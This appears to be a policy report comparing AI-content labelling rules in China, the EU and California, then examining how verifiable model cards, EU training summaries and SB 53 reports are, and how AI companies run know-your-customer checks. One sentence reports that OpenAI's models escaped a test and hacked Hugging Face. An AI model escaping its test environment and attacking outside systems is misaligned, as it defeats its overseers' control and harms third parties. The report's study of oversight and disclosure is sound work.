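The other loophole is that a platform must read a file's metadata but need not search for AI content that has none. Yu Yonghe, the official responsible for the technical side of the rules, wrote that regulators wanted to spare platforms the cost of searching, so they relied on users' declarations and whatever traces the platforms happened to identify (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes detection as a duty but finds no binding standard for how well platforms must do it. Under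 either interpretation, a platform that misses most disguised AI videos has not clearly broken the rule.

### The EU's procedure

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a generative AI system to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The "deployer", a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must tell viewers when it publishes a deepfake. A similar duty covers AI-written text on matters of public interest.

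The law firm Reed Smith sets out the dates:

- 2 August 2026: deployers must label deepfakes. New AI systems must mark their output.
- 2 December 2026: systems that were already on the market must mark their output too.
- 2 February 2027: providers must have a way for watermark detection to work across systems.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from June 2026, explains how to comply. One half covers marking, and the other covers visible labels and includes an EU icon that anyone may use. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate in July, so signing it gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. Signing does not prove compliance, and national authorities can still investigate, but they may treat adherence to the code as a reason to reduce a fine.

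Article 50 largely leaves out platforms. Under the Commission's final guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to use labels, but Article 50 does not require them to.

Suppose someone uses AI to make a realistic video of a bombed bridge and posts it on X. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the AI company to mark the file, but it places no duty on X, or on the person posting the video if they act in a purely personal capacity. Viewers might therefore see no label even if all three follow the Act.

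Another law, the Digital Services Act, covers part of this gap. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, public security and other public interests. It suggests prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure, and the Commission's guidelines on elections also recommend them. A platform that does nothing effective about deepfakes could therefore face enforcement action, but a single missing label is not a violation in itself. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that neither the law nor the public guidance specifies what the label should look like or which detection methods platforms should use.

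Platforms have set different rules for labeling AI content. Instagram requires users to label realistic AI videos and audio but not images. X offers a label but doesn't require users to apply it.

By 5 December the marking duty had applied to existing systems for only three days, so it is too early to say whether the duty has changed anything.

### California's procedure

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool for checking whether content came from their system. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

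The free tools may not be much help against someone determined to deceive. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to check files for provenance data in a widely adopted format, show users when the data reliably indicate that a file is AI-generated, and let users inspect the data. Where technically feasible, platforms may not knowingly remove the data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give buyers the option to record a photo's origin.

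| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark the file | AI service providers | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with over 1 million monthly users |
| Who must show a label | AI services, users and platforms | Professional users who publish deepfakes | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users |
| Who can impose a cost | Internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | National authorities | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels, through the courts |
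| When the duty to show a label began or begins | September 2025 | August 2026 | January 2027 |

California's approach most directly targets the failures in the upload tests, where platforms received marked files, didn't label them and then removed the marks. It does little about files that were never marked.

Researchers could test whether platforms label AI content when the law requires it by uploading the same marked files to the same platforms in December 2026 and again in the spring. The December upload would provide a baseline, which they could not get if they started in January. A third round before the EU's February deadline would help separate the effects of the two laws.

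### What China has punished

The first known action against apps over labelling came in November 2025. Chinese regulators summoned the operators of a batch of apps, set deadlines for corrections, and had some apps removed from app stores or shut down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

On 28 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration named three products that had broken the labelling rules. China Daily identifies them as the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, an app for creating and chatting with AI characters. Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) reports that all three belong to ByteDance, which also owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), from China's state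 news agency Xinhua, reports that the regulator questioned the operators, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible. It mentions no fine.

TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists breaches of three laws and rules, including the national Cybersecurity Law, but does not give the amount of any fine. Public naming may still hurt a company that needs the same regulator's permission to launch its next AI service. The penalized platforms are tools for making content, so the case shows China enforcing the duty to mark it, but offers little evidence about whether the platforms where people watch it show a label.

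Most of the large numbers come from campaigns against social media accounts and apps. The figures below come from TechNode, Yicai Global (2026), 王's *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| Announced | What regulators reported | What the campaign covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Over 543,000 items removed, 13,421 accounts penalised | Unlabelled AI content, invented stories, impersonation |
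| May 2026 | Over 520,000 short videos removed, 68,000 accounts penalised | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify videos |
| July 2026 | Over 14,000 AI products and 6 million items removed, 26,000 accounts blocked | Unregistered models, weak safety checks, poisoned data, faulty labels |
| September 2026 | Over 5.61 million items removed, action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |

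None of these announcements separates missing labels from the other offences. An account that used AI to impersonate a celebrity might have faced the same penalty even if it had labelled every post. The campaigns may also overlap, so adding up the rows could count some cases twice.

In March, China's regulator told 12 large platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. In May it extended the scheme to every platform and set six compulsory types of tag for short videos, including one for AI-generated material, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026). Platforms must make users choose a tag before a video goes online. This prevents users from forgetting to add a tag, but they can still deliberately choose the wrong one.

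### How much of China's AI content has a label

By official counts, AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months of the rules, and platforms put notices on more than 220 million, Yu wrote. A year after the rules began, Beijing's regulator reported that 68 companies in the city had labelled 597 billion items at the point of generation, and that over 800 million had been labelled during distribution (MLex, *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels*, 2026).

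Coverage can't be calculated from these figures because the regulators don't report how many AI-generated posts appeared on the platforms. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger gives about 0.13% for Beijing, but this is a poor measure of coverage because the larger figure includes text, much of which is presumably chatbot answers that nobody ever posts.

In February 2026, ChinaTalk found an abundance of unlabeled AI videos on Chinese social media. In early June, after more campaigns, the OCPL study still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote. Neither used a systematic sample, so these outside observations show that the gaps persisted, but not how large they are or whether they have shrunk.

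OCPL compares the campaigns with the volume of uploads, which exceeds 130 million videos a day on the Chinese internet. The 543,000 items in the February announcement equal about 0.4% of one day's videos. Removal alone is therefore unlikely to keep up, though the comparison doesn't prove that enforcement failed, because a penalty can also deter people who never receive one.

China's hidden labels are as easy to remove as content credentials, and the same study describes other ways people avoid them. People bring in videos from foreign generators, which don't have to use China's format. People in China can also use a virtual private network to reach Seedance 2.0, an overseas service run by ByteDance that adds no visible watermark by default.

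Some people pay to remove labels. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports removal tools on sale from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services costing thousands. Dreamina offers a legal alternative by giving paying subscribers output without the visible label.

Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. Writers on Rednote and Weibo have complained about this, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that a person made the picture. A regulator that measured only missed AI content would push platforms to flag more human work, so a useful detection standard would need to limit both errors.

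Indicator's method could also be used on Chinese platforms. Someone with accounts on Douyin, Rednote, Weibo and WeChat could upload a few hundred files from Chinese and foreign generators, along with some photographs and drawings by people, and count the labels after a day. The result would be better evidence about compliance than all the penalty figures so far.

### Labels that also trace

China's visible label informs viewers, while the hidden one also helps the authorities trace where content came from. Yu says the system should show "who generated it," among other things, and names national security as one of its purposes. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that in one investigation of AI-generated fake news, the time needed to trace responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12.

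The hidden label contains the AI company's name and a number for the content, and the company may have records linking that number to a user. Such records would help identify a fraudster who has cloned someone's voice, but they would work just as well for identifying someone who made a satirical video of an official.

ChinaTalk's writer saw hardly any political dissent among the AI videos on Chinese platforms, while clips mocking foreign rivals circulated without much trouble. This is one person's impression, but it fits how the campaigns work. A platform can fix a missing label by adding one, so the millions of removals that regulators report are mostly of speech they wanted gone. Some of that speech is harmful by anyone's standard, and some may only be unwelcome to the government.

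A label doesn't need this tracing function. A government could require a mark that shows only that a file is AI-generated, which is enough for viewers to see a notice. Finding the people who make fraudulent videos would then be harder, and a legislature would have to decide whether to accept that tradeoff.

### What viewers believe

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*) ran an experiment in mid-2024 with 3,861 British adults, recruited by a survey company from randomly selected addresses. Everyone read a news article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC web page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

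The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of its range. It also made readers slightly less interested in the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for it or their worry about misinformation in general.

Both groups read the same words, so the label made people doubt an article whether or not it was true, which is a drawback when the content is accurate. The effect was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, and at the time about half the public had heard little or nothing about the technology. People who now see such labels every day may react less. The experiment tested a written article, and people may respond differently to a video of an event that never happened.

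In China, 76.4% of internet users surveyed one month after the rules took effect had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them, according to Yu. The body that ran the survey also helps write the standards. People who say a label helps them may be no better at telling real videos from fake ones.

Other research suggests that labels don't undo the effect of a deepfake. In a 2026 paper on the "continued influence" of deepfake videos despite warnings, Clark and Lewandowsky examined what happens when viewers know a video is fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite it among several studies that question how well labels work. Some of those studies found that labels reduce belief in true claims, or increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. Others found that people engage less with labelled posts, which gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

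The effect on unlabelled posts matters most while many AI posts go unlabelled. Of the 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined from their risk-related searches, 43 were deepfakes. Only 14 of those had a label, which left 29 deepfakes among the 386 unlabelled posts. A viewer who trusted every unlabelled post would have been wrong about one in 13 of them.

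## How to write a model card that someone can check

A developer writes the card for its own model, chooses most of the tests and reports the results. Outsiders can check the card only if they can repeat those tests or see the records behind them. Few cards allow either, and the laws that now require such documents in California and the EU only partly solve this problem.

### The card of 2018

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model they release. At the time, people often discovered a model's faults only after it was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

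The proposed card has nine fields. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Field | What the developer writes | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, and which version and type it is | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses to avoid | Fun uses, such as adding cartoon smiles; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
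| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Tested by age and gender; skin type is relevant but the data lack it |
| Metrics | Which errors the developer measures, and at what cut-off | Four error rates at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested on, and why | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, where possible | Training portion of CelebA |
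| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | A much higher false discovery rate for older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and precautions | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested | Race and skin type |

The choice of metric can hide a fault or reveal it. Three of the error rates on the card are:

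```
false negative rate  = missed smiles ÷ all smiling faces
false positive rate  = false alarms ÷ all unsmiling faces
false discovery rate = false alarms ÷ all faces marked as smiling
```

Suppose a detector misses 10% of smiles and raises a false alarm on 5% of unsmiling faces in every group. Among 1,000 photos of older men, 300 of them smiling, it correctly marks 270 as smiling and wrongly marks 35. Its false discovery rate, the share of its "smile" labels that are wrong, is 35 ÷ 305, or 11.5%. Among 1,000 photos of younger women, 600 of them smiling, it correctly marks 540 and wrongly marks 20, a rate of 3.6%. A card with only the miss and false alarm rates would show no difference between the groups, although a "smile" label is about three times as likely to be wrong for the older men.

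An outsider with a copy of the smile detector could repeat its test, because the card lists the public dataset, the groups and the cut-off. The second example, a card for a tool that scores the toxicity of online comments, is harder to check in full because the tool's training data are proprietary. But the test sentences came from a published set, and they showed that the tool's first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a fault some users had already noticed. The fifth version did much better, so the card would have been wrong about the tool if nobody had updated it.

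Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and that no standard was likely to prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

### From one task to a whole product

A smile detector does one thing, so its developer can list its uses and test most of them. The developer of a general-purpose language model, which can write software, answer medical questions and discuss chemistry, has to choose which of many possible harms to look for. The filters, hidden instructions and tools that the company puts around the model also affect what users experience. Developers therefore began to describe the whole product in a system card, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in March 2023.

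A frontier developer's card may now also cover the level of risk at which the company would withhold a model, the outside groups that tested the model before release, and how the company protects the model's weights from theft. The 2018 template has no separate field for any of these.

In an older survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Liang and colleagues found that only 44.2% of models had a card and that the cards varied widely in structure and content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites the survey as a sign that the industry did not have good habits of documentation before the law addressed it.

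### What companies published by choice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest measurement of voluntary disclosure. It scores the flagship models of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, from public documents (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then contest its score or disclose more, which added almost 10 points on average.

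The summary of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both release their models' weights.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, often to make the test stricter, left only nine unchanged, and scored a different set of companies. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not for its 2025 model. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

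For anyone who wants to check a card, the most useful results concern how many companies published the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests:

| Subject of the test | Companies that reported results | Companies that published enough to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 12 of 13 | 2 |
| Risks, reported at release | 4 of 13 | 1 |
| Whether safety measures work | 3 of 13 | 0 |

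By this standard, companies released nine of the 13 flagship models without adequate risk results. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, so even the 12 sets of capability results are hard to interpret.

Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The first field of the 2018 card was meant for much the same information. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run, which the duties in California and the EU depend on.

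Wan and colleagues suggest commercial reasons for the pattern. Good capability results attract customers, while a published risk could become evidence in a lawsuit, and companies facing copyright claims have reason to keep quiet about their data. But IBM met all 34 indicators on resources, so secrecy is partly a choice. Openness may also have been easier for IBM than it would be for its rivals, since IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at only $10 million.

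The Index scores whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. Finding the disclosures also took effort. For the six companies that submitted nothing, the researchers also used an AI agent to search the public documents. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the human team had overlooked, and on an average of eight it missed material that the team had found.

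A later review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), used more than 150 documents from 13 organisations to examine what companies publish once people are using their models. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and what it might do to jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. It rated the leading organisations' progress in sharing usage data as "significant", and everyone else's as "limited" in one summary table and "moderate" in the other. It also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels, where governments may see it but the public cannot.

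### What California requires

The transparency report that California's SB 53 requires at each release turns part of the system card into a legal document. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer's report must contain:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
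- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use

The list covers model details and intended use, as the 2018 card does, but omits the card's metrics, data and test results.

Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their safety framework. A developer can put all of this in a system card instead of a separate report.

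The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. The duty to keep information does not clearly cover raw test records that the developer never put in the report.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires both a confidential document and a public one. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, training compute and energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must add details of their evaluations and adversarial tests. This documentation is closer to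 a full system card than anything California's law requires, but the provider does not have to publish it.

The public document is a summary of the content used to train the model. The AI Office's template is six pages long and has three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and how the provider processed the data. The list covers public datasets, private data, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must publish the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day it puts the model on the EU market. If the provider trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

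The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights. A novelist might want to know whether a model learned from a pirated copy of her book, and a website owner needs the name of a company's crawler (the program that collects web pages) to block it. They can learn little from the summary about whether the model is dangerous.

### The year before enforcement

Providers of new models had to publish a training summary from 2 August 2025 and had a template for it, but the AI Office could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* puts the maximum fine for a missing summary at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

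OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series soon afterwards. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful training summary for any of them, only very brief descriptions in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none, though four smaller providers had each published one. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that the total was still four in late March.

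The large companies published their summaries just before the deadline. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported that it had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

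Enforcement is the most likely reason for the rush. Companies also needed time to work out what the template required, and Google and OpenAI had said in January that they were doing so. But that need alone doesn't explain why OpenAI finished two summaries in the last week of July.

By early December, the running tally in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 summaries, with 46 models lacking one. These totals don't give a compliance rate, because the 80 include summaries for old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1, that may not need one until 2027. All six companies that had published nothing in January now had at least one summary on the list.

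### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues divide the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave a contact address. The grading works as follows:

1. An evaluator marks each answer 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient).
2. The evaluator multiplies the mark by a weight, so that details of data sources count for more than routine information.
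3. The marks feed into scores for transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (accessible and comprehensible).
4. Each score becomes a percentage and then a letter from A to F.

A model's score excludes questions that don't apply to that model. A second person reviews the first evaluator's marks, which is a weaker safeguard than the independent scoring in the Transparency Index.

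The Swiss AI Initiative's document for its Apertus models scored highest of the first five, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A file that accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. In response to the template's questions about data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it omitted the section on users' data. Microsoft had not labelled this file as its legal summary, so the low scores may be for a document written for another purpose.

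In August the typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab found that most providers named Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. No provider listed the websites it had crawled itself. Some used phrases such as "may use" about filters for illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether they filtered anything. The summaries were also hard to find, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act.

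By December the lab had graded 64 summaries. For transparency, 15 received an A or a B, 46 a C or C+, and three a D or D+. For usefulness, 27 received a D+ or worse. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated a month after enforcement began, received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as the company's July summaries. The threat of fines seems to have led companies to publish summaries, but not yet to make them more informative.

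A summary can be lawful and still get a C, because the AI Accountability Lab counts the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who do more than the minimum. The AI Act's explanatory text also asks for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed. The lab believes most providers are ticking boxes to avoid real compliance. The AI Office will have to decide where the legal minimum lies, and the lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Office is investigating.

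### Tracing one safety claim

Suppose a large developer's 2026 system card contains this typical claim: "In 300 attempts, testers obtained no expert-level help with making a biological weapon."

Seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, testers would still get this result about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by people with bad intentions could produce about 100 successes, and more if those people were more skilled or persistent than the testers.

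People in different positions could check different parts of it:

| Who | Access | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | The released product | Whether the model gives such help now |
| An academic researcher | The API, perhaps with free credits | The same, over many more attempts |
| An evaluator hired by the company | Whatever the contract allows, perhaps the model without its filters | Whether a fresh test gives a similar result |
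| An employee on the testing team | The original records | Whether the count is true and whether anyone discarded attempts |
| California's attorney general | Records obtained in an investigation or lawsuit | Whether the company misreported the test |
| The EU's AI Office | Technical documentation, on request | Whether the confidential account matches the public one |

A customer who obtains dangerous help has shown that the model is unsafe, but not that the card is false, because the card describes 300 past attempts that only someone with the records can verify. The customer would also probably be breaking the company's terms of use.

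Publishing all the prompts would make the test repeatable, but in this case it might hand useful material to the people the company wants to stop. The Transparency Index gives no credit for reproducibility without the code and prompts, so a low mark there can sometimes reflect a sensible precaution. The developer can still make the claim much easier to check:

```
Claim        no expert-level help in 300 attempts (rules out rates above 1%)
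Model        exact version released; filters switched off
Testers      12 biologists, 25 attempts each, two days per person
Grading      two graders; written definition of "expert-level"; 9 disagreements
Exclusions   14 attempts dropped after software failures
Records      prompts and answers kept for five years; hash of the file: 71d0...e3
Checked by   named outside evaluator, who chose 50 of the prompts
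```

The hash is the same kind of fingerprint that content credentials use. It doesn't reveal the prompts, but if an investigator later asks for the file, the company cannot substitute an edited one without being detected. The line on exclusions matters because dropping 14 attempts is harmless if the software crashed, but dishonest if the model had answered the question. An outside evaluator can confirm which happened without publishing the answers.

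A company's liability under SB 53 depends on how the claim or the testing went wrong. If five attempts succeeded and the company reported none, it made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the graders honestly failed to recognise a dangerous answer, the company could rely on the exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the testers left the filters on and the company also sells access without them, the claim is accurate but could still be unlawfully misleading. And if the company's framework promised tests without filters, skipping them would breach SB 53 even if everything on the card was true.

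### Missing, empty and false cards

A model card can be missing, too sparse to be useful, or untrue. Someone deciding where to complain needs to know which of these problems a law covers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Missing card | Covered: a large developer can be penalised for failing to publish its report | Covered for the training summary; the Act requires no public safety card |
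| Empty card | Covered if a required item is absent; no standard for how much detail the summaries need | Covered in principle: the training summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the template |
| False card | Covered for catastrophic risk and for compliance with the company's own framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | A false summary fails the duty, and giving the AI Office incorrect information on request is a separate breach |

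Outsiders can spot a missing card, as the lab in Dublin did with a search engine. Identifying an empty card takes expertise, and people may disagree about how much detail is enough. A false card may look better than an honest one, and exposing it usually takes someone with access to the company's records. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and these employees may be the most likely source of evidence.

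The training summaries have the same problem. OpenAI states in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. The claim is clear and affects which data the summary has to cover, but nobody outside the company can test it by using the model.

California's SB 53 has two further gaps. Its ban on false statements applies to every frontier developer, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large ones. The ban also covers only statements about catastrophic risk and its management. It would not cover a false claim that a model treats job applicants of all races equally, the kind of claim model cards were invented for, though other laws might.

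### Can disclosure work without verification?

The main objection to SB 53 is that companies set their own standards and assess their own work. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said a July 2025 draft set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain what they do. Amendments then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the committee's later analysis. A company can report that no outside evaluator was involved and still comply, and the law doesn't require any agency to check whether a transparency report is accurate.

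In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI preferred the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI also wanted federal agencies to be able to set standards and enforce them.

Defenders can reply that SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, and makes failure to do so punishable in itself. Before SB 53, a company that promised to test every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped one mainly risked embarrassment. GovAI describes the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims.

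This reply is strongest when the promise is specific. A court can apply a promise such as "We will test every model for its ability to evade human control and publish the results on the day of release", but "We will take appropriate steps to understand emerging risks" is almost impossible to break. SB 53 gives a company some reason to prefer the vaguer wording. It also lets a company change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum for these promises, though public pressure may stop a company from weakening them too visibly.

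A specific promise can help outsiders check what a developer has done, as a dispute from September 2026 shows. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that this may have broken SB 53. The group didn't need access to the models, because it could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had published. That comparison doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law, and only the attorney general can bring a case. It also wouldn't have detected false results in a published assessment.

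OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The ban on false statements could also make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that companies would be safest if they didn't talk about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception should reassure careful speakers, though a company's lawyers may still advise silence in interviews and blog posts. But a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. The ban is more likely to make that summary shorter and less frank than to silence companies completely, because a developer that gives no numbers has fewer statements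 to defend.

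## How AI companies verify who uses their models

The largest AI companies now check some customers' identities, mainly those who want the most capable models or fewer safeguards. They borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) procedure from banks. The law requires banks to run these checks, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves whom to check and what to do about a suspicious customer. Resellers also weaken the checks, because they stand between the company and the people who use its models.

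### How a bank does it

Suppose a small firm that imports machine parts wants to open a bank account. The bank goes through six steps:

1. Identify the customer. The bank asks for the firm's name, address and registration number, and for the names of the people who own or control it.
2. Verify the documents. It compares the firm's details with the company register, and the director's passport with the director's face.
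3. Screen the names against sanctions lists, which name people and organisations that the bank may not serve.
4. Grade the risk. A firm that trades with a high-risk country has to answer more questions than a local bakery.
5. Watch behaviour. If the importer expected to send $20,000 a month to Italy and instead receives $900,000 in a week from strangers, someone at the bank looks into it.
6. Report. If the bank suspects a crime, it sends a suspicious-activity report to a government body, and it may not tell the customer.

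A criminal with a genuine passport and no record will pass the first three steps. The bank then has to rely on the last three, which continue for as long as the account is open.

AI companies have versions of all six:

| Step | Bank | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Every account holder | Some customers, often when they ask for a particular model or feature |
| Verify documents | Identity papers and company records | Much the same, often with a live selfie |
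| Screen | Sanctions lists | Sanctions, and countries the company doesn't serve |
| Grade risk | Mostly by who the customer is | Mostly by what the customer wants the model to do |
| Watch behaviour | Payments | Requests to the model |
| Report | A government body, by law | Other companies or the authorities, mostly by choice |

Banks have a legal duty to verify their customers' identities, which AI companies mostly lack. American sanctions law applies to AI companies as it does to other American businesses, but it doesn't require them to ask users for identity documents. Governments have tried to make data centres run identity checks, but no general American law requires an AI company to identify everyone who uses its models.

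Bank supervisors can also penalise a bank for poor customer checks, even if they can't trace a particular crime to those checks. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its failure to control money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. An AI company with equally poor checks might lose customers' trust, but no equivalent supervisor examines its procedures.

The third is a single body that receives the reports, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. If someone spreads suspicious payments across five banks, each bank sees only part of the pattern, but the Treasury can combine their reports. Someone who spreads a harmful project across three AI companies is harder to spot, because each company decides separately what to share and with whom. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a suspicious customer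 would not normally count as one.

Banks' customer checks haven't stopped money laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. That figure doesn't count the crimes the checks deterred, but it is a reason not to expect too much from AI companies copying the banks.

### What OpenAI checks

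In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, expected the check to help OpenAI block malicious developers and tie each developer to one organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*).

OpenAI's verification scheme now has two parts, and the company may ask for either or both, according to its *API Organization Verification*. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name, address and accurate information about its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's products. It may also have to supply a tax or registration number and show that the applicant is authorised to act for it. The review may include checking these details against official records and "compliance or risk screening".

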